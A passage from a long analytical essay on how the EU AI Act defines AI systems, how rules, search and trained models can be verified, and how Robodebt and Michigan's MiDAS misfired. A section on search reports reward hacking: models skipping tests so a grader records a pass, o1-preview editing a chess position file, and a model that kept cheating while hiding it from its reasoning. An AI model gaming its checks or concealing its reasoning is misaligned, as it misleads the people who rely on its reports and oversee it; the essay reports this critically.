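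Most of the Act's definition also describes ordinary software. A payroll program runs on a machine, has an objective, calculates wages without help, and causes money to move. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model with frozen parameters qualifies as easily as one that keeps learning. Poretschkin and Naeven point out that autonomy in the Act is closer to plain automation. The sense common in AI textbooks, where a system relies on what it has perceived and learned rather than on what its designer supplied, might have been a useful test. The definition therefore separates AI from ordinary software almost entirely by whether the system "infers".

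Recital 12 uses "infer" to mean both producing an output from an input and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The bank's logistic regression produces an output when it turns a customer's late payments into a probability of default. The model itself was derived earlier, when a program set its weights from data on past customers. The European Commission says the first kind of inference happens mainly when a system is used and the second mainly when it is built, and it reads Article 3(1) as referring to the building phase.

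The recital also excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Yet it counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches, whose rules people usually write, among the techniques that enable inference. One could try to reconcile these statements by stressing the words "execute operations". A benefits program that refuses everyone above an income limit carries out an operation that somebody spelled out, whereas MYCIN's engine selected which rules to try and combined their certainty factors into a conclusion about a patient the rule writers had never seen. But this is a difference of degree, because a benefits program with 500 interlocking rules would also produce results that nobody had written down.

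### Expert systems and chess programs

The Commission tried to settle such cases in guidelines, which it released on February 6, 2025, according to National Law Review's *Understanding the Scope of “Artificial Intelligence (AI) System” Definition* (2025), and formally adopted on July 29. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

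At first sight, the Act covers expert systems. In paragraph 39, the European Commission lists them among logic- and knowledge-based approaches, along with "search and optimisation methods". Its "prominent example" is the early expert system for medical diagnosis, a description that fits MYCIN almost exactly. The Commission writes that such systems learn from knowledge that experts have encoded, not from data, which is close to what Haas and Hendrix called learning by being told.

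Paragraph 55 is harder to reconcile with this. In it, the Commission contrasts self-driving cars with simpler products that cannot handle as much complexity, and mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The word "certain" allows both statements to be true. A monitor that sounds an alarm when a pulse passes 120 might be sold as an expert system even though it only compares two numbers. However, the Commission describes non-AI systems as typically relying on historical data, scientific data or predefined rules, and MYCIN also relied on predefined rules, so a manufacturer whose product falls between the alarm and MYCIN has no test to apply.

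Databases are easier to classify. Under paragraph 39, a knowledge-based system can "reason" by sorting, searching and matching, while under paragraph 46, database software that sorts and filters records is basic data processing. The two paragraphs are consistent if a program must also apply encoded knowledge about its subject to count as reasoning. The shop database that meets Mitchell's definition of learning would then fall outside the Act.

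The chess program in paragraph 48 is the worst conflict among the hand-written systems. The European Commission excludes minimax search with a heuristic evaluation function from the definition of AI because such a program can judge positions without first learning from data. But paragraph 39 counts expert systems as AI even though they don't learn from data either, so the same reason would exclude an expert system such as MYCIN.

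Limiting "search" in paragraph 39 to search through encoded knowledge, such as MYCIN's search for rules relevant to a goal, would not exclude Deep Blue's search through moves, since it is hard to see why its mostly hand-written evaluation function isn't encoded knowledge of chess. It helps a little that the Commission says only that systems of these kinds "may" fall outside the definition. If a court had to choose, paragraph 39 has better support in the Act, because Recital 12 names knowledge-based approaches and does not mention heuristics.

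The guidelines give clearer results for programs that mix search with learning. Samuel's checkers player would meet the Act's definition of an AI system only because of its two learning procedures. Stockfish 12, which added a trained network to the search, meets the definition on any reading that treats games like other uses. Stockfish 11 is doubtful because its developers used test games to tune a hand-written evaluation.

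### Paragraph 42 and logistic regression

Paragraph 42 has caused the most argument. In it the European Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission says such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". A possible sign of this is that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years".

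The sentence has two readings. On the narrow reading, only separate systems that make an established method, such as regression, run faster are excluded. On the broad reading, regression models themselves are excluded. Neither makes good technical sense, because logistic regression is a model and optimisation is how a computer finds its weights. Poretschkin and Naeven note that speeding up or approximating optimisation normally has nothing to do with what a regression model is for.

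The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected the day after the first release, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It supports the narrow reading with paragraph 45, where the Commission distinguishes adjustments that improve a system's computing performance from adjustments to its decision-making model. A program that uses logistic regression to assess eligibility for public assistance adjusts a decision-making model, so the Irish Council concludes that the Act covers it.

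The Council also objects to the reasoning. Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and any one of the three should be enough. A model with the capacity to infer therefore cannot be basic data processing, contrary to paragraph 42. The Council also calls it irrelevant how long people have used a method. The Commission did not change the sentences the Council criticised in the version it adopted in July.

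The objection about age seems right. The Commission's guidelines count early medical expert systems, which date from the 1970s, as AI. Neural networks have read bank cheques since the 1990s. A test based on long use would write the AI effect into law, and products would drop out of the Act as people got used to them.

The broad reading also conflicts with paragraph 33, where the Commission counts a spam filter as AI whatever formula it uses. Spam filters are commonly built with logistic regression or naive Bayes. If the Act excluded regression, it could cover one filter and not another trained on the same mail, because only the first had a hidden layer.

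The European Commission's guidelines leave out some systems that are plainly machine learning. Paragraph 43 gives the example of a trained model that approximates the behaviour of clouds and passes its estimates to a conventional weather model, and paragraph 44 describes a model that predicts network traffic so that a satellite operator can allocate bandwidth. Both get their behaviour from data, and either could be a deep network, at the top of Poretschkin and Naeven's five-level scale. The Commission leaves them out because they make an existing calculation more efficient. The line therefore depends partly on what the learned part is for, which is easier to defend than a test based on age.

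Paragraph 49 adds another test, which excludes a system from the definition if a "basic statistical learning rule" could achieve its performance, even if the system technically uses machine learning. The Commission's examples include forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and a shop's sales from its average past sales. If "basic" means an average, the test excludes neither of the credit scorecards described earlier, because both easily beat an average.

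If "basic" includes logistic regression, the test gives strange results. Hoadley's logistic regression slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network, so the network would fall outside the Act. A supplier could avoid the Act by building a worse network. An unchanged system could also fall outside the Act when a competitor found a simple formula that performed as well.

### What can be said for the guidelines

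Recital 12 required the Commission to distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software", but definitions of learning that include logistic regression tend to include averages too. Lawmakers had already considered a definition that covered nearly everything. A shop owner who forecasts sales from last month's mean should not need a lawyer to find out whether that is AI, and the guidelines give a usable answer for spreadsheets, sales dashboards and averages.

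Proportionality is another argument for drawing the line narrowly. Compliance takes money and attention, and regulators have limited staff, so it makes sense to focus on systems whose behaviour is hard to foresee. A narrow line would spare credit scorecards, for example, which Poretschkin and Naeven describe as widely used and accepted by regulators, with documentation, approval, monitoring and periodic review already in place. Adding a second set of duties for them might achieve little.

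This argument is weaker than it looks, because other parts of the Act already keep its requirements proportionate. In paragraph 63 the European Commission observes that most AI systems will face no requirements, since the heavy duties depend on the risk of the use. If the shop's forecast were AI, it still wouldn't be high-risk. The exclusion mainly spares the owner the Article 4 duty to support AI literacy among staff. It matters most in high-risk uses, where a simple formula helps to decide who gets a loan or a benefit. The defence there has to be that simple formulas are less dangerous. That is plausible for opacity, since anyone can read two weights, but a formula with two weights can carry over past discrimination in lending, as a model with two million can. If banks already document their scorecards as thoroughly as the defence assumes, including them in the Act would add little work.

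The guidelines have also left commercially important cases uncertain. During the Commission's consultation, industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression should count as AI at all. In June 2026, more than a year after the guidelines were first released, Poretschkin and Naeven found that practitioners and regulators were still unsure. The Commission sensibly warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list is possible, but this limits how much certainty examples can give.

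### One credit score under both readings

Suppose the bank in the earlier example refuses the loan to the riskier of the two customers, to whom the logistic regression gave a default probability of 0.77. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so if the model is an AI system, it will normally be a high-risk one.

On the inclusive reading, it is enough that a program derived the two weights and *b* from data. On the strict reading, the result is basic data processing, because people fixed the formula and used the data only to set its numbers. Poretschkin and Naeven treat both readings as possible, and place the threshold at level 1 of their scale for the inclusive reading and level 3 for the strict one.

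| | Inclusive reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the model | High-risk AI system | Not an AI system |
| Records of past customers | Must meet the Act's quality criteria for training, validation and test data | No duty under the Act |
| Paperwork | Technical documentation and a quality management system | None under the Act |
| The refused applicant | Can ask the bank under Article 86 to explain the system's role in the decision | Has to rely on other laws |
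| If a decision tree had chosen the bands | Still high-risk | High-risk, because the data built part of the structure |

The last row shows an odd result of the strict reading, which would bring Poretschkin and Naeven's automatic scorecard under the Act but not their almost equally accurate manual one.

The inclusive reading is better. It fits Recital 12's phrase about deriving models from data and avoids the contradiction in paragraph 42. It also gives the credit scoring entry in Annex III something to cover, since logistic regression is a standard way to build a score. The strongest evidence for the strict reading is that the Commission mentioned logistic regression in a passage about exclusions, but a non-binding passage so unclear is a poor basis for exempting an industry.

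EU data protection law would give the applicant some protection whether or not the score counts as AI. In a 2023 case, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had only calculated a probability and left the lending decision to a bank. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly on" it. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that in October 2026 the German court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and required it to explain how it weighs each type of data. A lower court in Dresden must now rehear four cases. So the AI Act's definition matters less for whether an applicant can get an explanation than for what the bank must do before it uses the model.

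### The 2026 amendment and the courts

An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026 and delayed the high-risk rules, which would have applied from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include credit assessment (National Law Review), and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. According to the official text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the delay was due to late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

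The amendment did not change the definition. Its changes to Article 3 concern the term "safety component" and two categories of smaller company. But other parts of the text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are relevant to the disputed programs. Under the new wording of Article 10(6), developers of high-risk systems that involve no training of models must meet the data requirements only for their test data. This provision would be pointless if every AI system had to learn from data.

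A new Annex XIV goes further. It lists types of AI system so that inspection bodies can state which ones they are competent to assess, and one entry covers symbolic AI, expert systems, and systems "based on search and optimisation". The entry describes systems that already meet the definition, so it doesn't make every search program AI. But it does mean that some search programs are AI under binding law, which makes the Commission's reason for excluding the chess program even harder to accept.

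A transitional rule also affects credit scores. A high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A bank with an old scorecard could therefore stay exempt for years even on the inclusive reading, but it would have to determine whether refitting the weights to newer customers is a significant change.

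As of late 2026, neither the Court of Justice nor any national authority appears to have ruled on what "infers" covers. Judges in Sofia have sent the Court two sets of questions on related points. In the *Yettel Bulgaria* case, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that Article 86 of the Act applied to the automatic calculation of fees. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports 17 questions. But Article 86 concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and phone billing isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so the Court could answer them without deciding what counts as an AI system. Software that only multiplies minutes by a tariff would in any case clearly be following rules that people defined.

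The other case, C-245/25, which EU Law Radar lists as pending, is a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers. An expert witness used software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", and the Sofia court asked whether it is a high-risk AI system. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes what is apparently the same software, which simulates a road accident from data that an expert enters. If it only applies the laws of motion, people defined its rules, and the Court would have to decide whether automation alone makes software an AI system. Recital 12 suggests that it doesn't. The Court could avoid this question too, because the relevant high-risk category covers systems for use by judicial authorities or on their behalf, and the commentary on EU Law Radar expresses doubt that an expert's arithmetic falls within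 it on a literal reading.

### The OECD and South Korea

The Act's definition closely follows the one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised in 2023. Both define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The OECD text lists autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence as ways in which AI systems differ, so neither is a condition. It has no equivalent of the Act's exclusion for rules defined solely by people. The omission matters less there, because the OECD definition gives governments a common vocabulary and meeting it creates no compliance costs. The EU adopted wording that was meant to be broad and then had to narrow it for a law with penalties.

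South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language. It describes an AI system, in terms close to the OECD's, as one that infers outputs. Loan screening is among its "high-impact" uses, so a Korean bank with the same three-number model faces much the same question as a European one. The bank would have to decide whether adding up two weighted features counts as judgement, and the Korean statute has no equivalent of the EU Act's Recital 12, which addresses when a program is too simple to qualify.

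## What can be checked in rules, search and trained models

One defence of laws that exempt hand-written programs is that these programs are easier to check. On this argument, people can read the rules and compare them with a specification of correct behaviour, and a program that meets its specification is safe.

Aviation has long relied on a similar argument. The US Federal Aviation Administration notes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) that conventional safety assurance methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design. The argument works for some programs, but each of its steps can fail.

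### Where the argument can fail

Someone can read every rule in a system and still not know what the rules do together. A person could read MYCIN's 500 or so rules in a day or two and still be surprised by the conclusion that a chain of twelve of them produces about a patient. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites a well-known computer science result that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. There may also be too much to read. Ammann (2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI* that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months.

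Even a readable program may have no specification to check it against. A payroll program can be checked against the tax rules. A credit scorecard is just as easy to read, but no document states which applicants will repay. Dietterich's point that inductive learners lack a specification therefore also applies to some hand-written programs, such as a scorecard whose points a loan officer chose.

The last step assumes that the specification covers everything that matters. For example, a small program that decides when a car must brake can meet its specification and still be dangerous.

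### A braking rule in code and in a network

Let *v* be the car's speed in metres per second and *d* the distance in metres to a stationary obstacle. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The rule is one line of code:

brake if *d* ≤ 0.5*v* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/16.

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) the car needs 10 metres for the delay and 25 to stop, so it brakes at 35 metres. The formula is right and a careful reader would approve it, but the car can still hit the obstacle if the program checks the distance ten times a second. If the obstacle is 35.5 metres away at one check, the car doesn't brake. It brakes at the next check, when the obstacle is 33.5 metres away, and hits it at about 5 metres per second.

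Someone who tries to prove that the car always stops in time will find this gap, because the proof has to cover what happens between checks. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 closes it. At the last check that did not trigger braking, the distance was more than 0.6*v* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/16. In the next tenth of a second a car at steady speed covers 0.1*v*, so more than 0.5*v* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/16 remains, which is enough to stop. This argument covers every speed and distance, which no number of test drives can do.

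A proof about a braking program applies to a real car only if its assumptions hold. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that starts to brake 35 metres from an obstacle would then hit it at about 7 metres per second, even though the program behaves exactly as proved. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on formal methods, argues more generally that a guarantee is only as good as its model of the world.

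Suppose that engineers train a small neural network to make the same decision, using examples at speeds up to 30 metres per second. Many networks use units that make their output a series of connected straight lines. Say this one learns the right braking distance at 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres per second and joins these points with straight lines. Between these speeds it brakes slightly early. At 15 metres per second, for example, it brakes at 24.6 metres instead of 23.1. Beyond 30 the last line continues, so at 40 metres per second the network brakes too late, at 111.5 metres instead of 124.

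Tests on held-out examples from the same data would find no late braking. An attempted proof would succeed for speeds up to 30, but for speeds up to 40 it would fail and produce the dangerous case. Proving things about this network is about as easy as proving them about the code, because both have two inputs and the same specification. Guy Katz and colleagues did this kind of verification in 2017 on prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with five inputs and 300 units.

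A network that takes camera images instead of two numbers can't be checked in the same way, because nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, which images contain a pedestrian. But if the hand-written rule gets *d* from a trained detector, the proof about the rule does not cover a pedestrian the detector missed.

| | Written rule | Small network given speed and distance | Network given camera images |
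|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Shows the formula and the assumed strength of the brakes | Shows the straight pieces, if there are few of them | Shows little about how it recognises an obstacle |
| Proof | Covers all speeds and distances, under stated assumptions | Covers a stated range, under the same assumptions | Covers narrow properties, such as giving the same answer after tiny changes to an image |
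| Testing | Estimates the failure rate in conditions like those of the test | The same | The same |

Testing works the same way for rules, search and trained models, and its results are easy to overrate. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a car which drives a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is weak evidence, since a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. Reaching 95% confidence in that rate takes about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result may stop holding if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

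### Search that finds the wrong best answer

An exhaustive search tries every option and keeps the one with the highest score, so no option can score higher than the one it returns. Trained models usually lack such a guarantee. The search's guarantee covers only the score, so it is useless or even harmful if the score is badly chosen.

Suppose the car has a planner that tries every braking plan for the next two seconds, picks the gentlest one that avoids a collision in that time, and then plans again. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second and an obstacle is 60 metres away. The gentlest plan is not to brake, because the car covers only 40 metres in two seconds. It then has 20 metres left and needs at least 25 to stop. The search made no mistake, and it used no training data.

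Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes about evolutionary search, the approach that set SpamAssassin's early scores. They write that researchers often learn from such experiments that they asked for something quite different from what they thought they had. In one case, a program-repair system had to fix a program that sorted lists. The test checked whether the output was in order, and the system found a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

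In the 1990s, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft after they hook onto a cable. Controllers scored well if they put little force on the aircraft. Some produced a simulated force that would have torn a real aircraft apart, but the number was too large for the computer to store, so it rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score.

These cases are a little closer to learning than the braking planner is, because simulated trials shaped the results, as they shaped Gallego's Craftax player. No records of real landings were used.

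Trained language models now do similar things. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training on programming tasks had learned to end a program early or skip its tests so that the grader recorded a pass. That year Palisade Research told several models to beat Stockfish at chess. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that stored the position, giving themselves a winning game.

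Feldt's solutions exploited the scoring program that had selected them, so he could correct the score and run the search again. The chess case had no single score to correct. Nobody had trained o1-preview to edit chess files, and it apparently applied a general tendency to take such shortcuts to a task with a new goal. Cheating can also be harder to detect in trained models. When Baker's team penalised their model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often went on cheating and stopped writing about it.

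One proposed remedy is to require a proof that the code is correct instead of relying on tests. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the code must be correct in every case. This is true of Baker's example, but a proof would not have helped with the sorting program if the specification had required only that the output be in order, because an empty list meets that requirement. Whoever writes the specification must also think to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

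### Reading simple classifiers and deep networks

Simple classifiers are often proposed as a compromise because they learn from data but people can still read them. The bank in the earlier example can read the two weights in its logistic regression and test the formula on held-out customers. Of 1,000 such customers given a default probability of 0.23, about 230 should default.

Neither check can detect a later change in customers' circumstances. If a recession doubles everyone's odds of default, about 375 of the next 1,000 similar customers will default, but the formula will still predict 230. The weights will look as sensible as before, and the held-out customers came from the same good years as the customers used to fit the formula. The bank will find out when the loans go bad, which may take many months.

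The simple model is easy to repair. If the odds have doubled for everyone, the bank only needs to raise the constant *b* from −3 to about −2.3. An engineer whose deep network has become less accurate usually has to retrain it and test everything again.

Interpretability researchers try to recover some of this readability in deep networks. Their most ambitious aim is to work out the procedure a network has learned and write it down, which has succeeded on a small scale. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracted the procedure learned by a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as ordinary Python code, which can be checked like a hand-written program. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data.

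Extracting a short program from a trained network probably has limits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket and can usually write the method as a program, but cannot write a program for recognising their own mother. If much of what a large network does is like recognising a person, there may be no short program to extract.

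Inspection can also mislead. Several popular methods for explaining neural networks give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as a statistician would.

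The post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a more hopeful finding by the company Goodfire, that most individual neurons in the language model it studied have one identifiable function. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%. The post expresses doubt about how much of this applies to the unpublished designs of the leading companies.

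Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both lowered their aims for interpretability research. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular problems. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. The team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

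Such tools are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anyone monitoring such a model by reading its text could miss important steps.

### Systems that stay fixed and systems that change

Regulators who approve these systems care less about whether people wrote them than about whether they keep changing. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned AI", which is static once in use, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting. The manufacturer can gather evidence for learned AI before approval, and every updated version needs its own assurance. Gathering such evidence before approval is impossible for learning AI because it has no final version to assess. The evidence would have to concern the learning process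 itself, which the FAA regards as a research problem.

Aircraft engineers usually start from a requirement for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and component, and show that each follows from the one above. In the braking example, the requirement to "stop before the obstacle" leads to a distance, then a formula, then a line of code. Requirements can't be traced down to the weights of a trained network, even a static one, because no single weight has a requirement of its own. The FAA suggests compensating for this with extensive stress tests, and starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

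Regulators also use the term "machine learning" loosely. The roadmap's example from aviation is ACAS X, a newer standard for systems that warn pilots of an impending collision. It replaced logic that engineers had designed around particular scenarios. The FAA says the risk models in ACAS X came from machine learning, but engineers calculated most of the system's advice by working backwards through a model of possible encounters, with penalties for collisions and needless alerts. This method is closer to search than to learning from examples, though recorded flights informed the model.

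The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first roadmap four years before the FAA, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), and makes a similar distinction. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models whose training ends before approval and excludes those that go on learning in flight. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications.

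The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells software for detecting an irregular heartbeat could plan to retrain it each year on new recordings and to release an update only if it still finds at least 95% of cases in a fixed test set. Once the agency authorises the plan, the company can make these changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one.

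This works because the agency approves limits on the change instead of each result. It suits devices that are retrained periodically better than devices that adjust themselves to every patient, because someone must run the tests before each update takes effect.

Language models that save notes between tasks do not fit neatly into either of the FAA's classes. The FAA distinguishes the classes in a footnote by whether the designer controls the algorithm directly or the algorithm adapts in operation. By that test, a model with a growing file of notes is learning AI, even though its weights never change. A hand-written system that lets users add rules would also count as learning AI.

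### Proofs of safety for AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to provide a numerical safety guarantee, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Their family of proposals, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee depends on this proof, whether the system is a readable program or an unreadable network.

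The world model can allow for uncertainty, such as whether the road is wet. Instead of assuming that the brakes slow the car by exactly 8 metres per second every second, engineers could require the proof to hold for any value from 3 to 8. At 20 metres per second, the car would then have to start braking about 79 metres away instead of 37. The guarantee is much stronger, but braking so early makes the car much less pleasant to ride in.

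Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a system acts ten times a second and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of a modelling error, the guarantee falls to about 96.5% after an hour (36,000 steps). That would be far too low for a car, so the accuracy of the world model matters at least as much as the proof.

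Critics doubt that such accuracy is possible where it would matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. The essay also considers whether one could prove a new virus harmless, and notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell.

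A reader of the essay objected that advocates had proposed something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This needs a list of forbidden sequences and a check on the machine, not a simulation of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least state theirs. That is a fair defence of writing assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write good ones for a chatbot. The specification would have to define harmful advice, and the world model would have to predict what people do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties.

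Later work has mostly moved towards the narrower aims. ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to show that AI could control things like power grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025 it cancelled a planned competition to develop specialised AI for this because ordinary models were improving quickly. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely by May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and made cybersecurity the first application. One candidate is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

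Security is a sensible place to start, since the specification can often be about the software itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives the example of proving that an AI agent can work only within approved systems. Verified software used to be too laborious for most projects, but according to the paper, coding agents should make it less so. The Lean proofs that AI models produced for open mathematical problems in 2026 make this quite believable. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours verified software, but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. Proving that an agent cannot leave its approved systems does not show that it will behave well inside them.

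Verification also has a theoretical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that for any fixed, sound proof system, some individual cases contain too much information for the system to certify, however much computing power it has. Many useful proofs are still possible, because engineers can design simple components to be verified, though this is harder with a large network that has already been trained.

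As machines take over the proofs, people are left to work on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these, and ARIA is funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the car, such a tool might prompt people to consider what happens when it rains.

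## Safety claims that depend on what a system is called

Checking a program against a specification takes time, so people who sell, run or defend software often argue from what kind of system it is instead. They say that it only follows rules, that it is advanced, or that someone has tested it. After an accident, they may say that the AI did it or that somebody set it up wrongly. These statements can be true and still be poor evidence about safety.

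### "It only follows rules"

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in August 2022, found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. If someone did not supply payslips to explain a mismatch, the scheme divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights.

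Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. A student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. The student owes nothing, but the scheme averages the annual income of A$16,900 to A$650 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be A$250 lower, so the scheme calculates a debt of 13 × A$250, or A$3,250.

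Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging suits only people with stable earnings all year. It is especially bad for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

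Robodebt's rule was unlawful however faithfully a computer applied it. A defender could reply that the arithmetic was correct and the fault lay in the policy. That is right, but it undermines "it only follows rules" as a safety claim, because the phrase only describes how a program runs. The option to correct the figures by sending in payslips was of limited help, because the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11 and few people keep payslips that long. Tribunals had been rejecting averaging in individual cases while the scheme went on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

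Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and went further by accusing people of fraud. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), opened to claimants in October 2013. According to the Sixth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency programmed it with logic trees, which are hand-written decision trees. If a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain answers, the claimant was found to have committed fraud. Notices and collection of money could then follow automatically.

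According to the claimants in the Sixth Circuit case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), one trigger for a MiDAS fraud finding was earning income during a quarter but reporting none for at least one week in it. This would flag a person who worked in January and February, lost the job and honestly reported no income in March.

The common claim that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time comes from a partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. The state had checked 22,427 of them by then, and 20,965 of those were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller picture and covers the cases that people had not appealed.

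| How the agency reached the finding of fraud | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

The 93% figure is correct for the first batch but too high overall. The investigators helped, but the state still reversed nearly half of the findings they had worked on.

The agency said in its defense that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. This distinguishes MiDAS from Robodebt, where averaging could show an overpayment where none existed. But fraud requires intent, and an unreturned questionnaire is very weak evidence of it.

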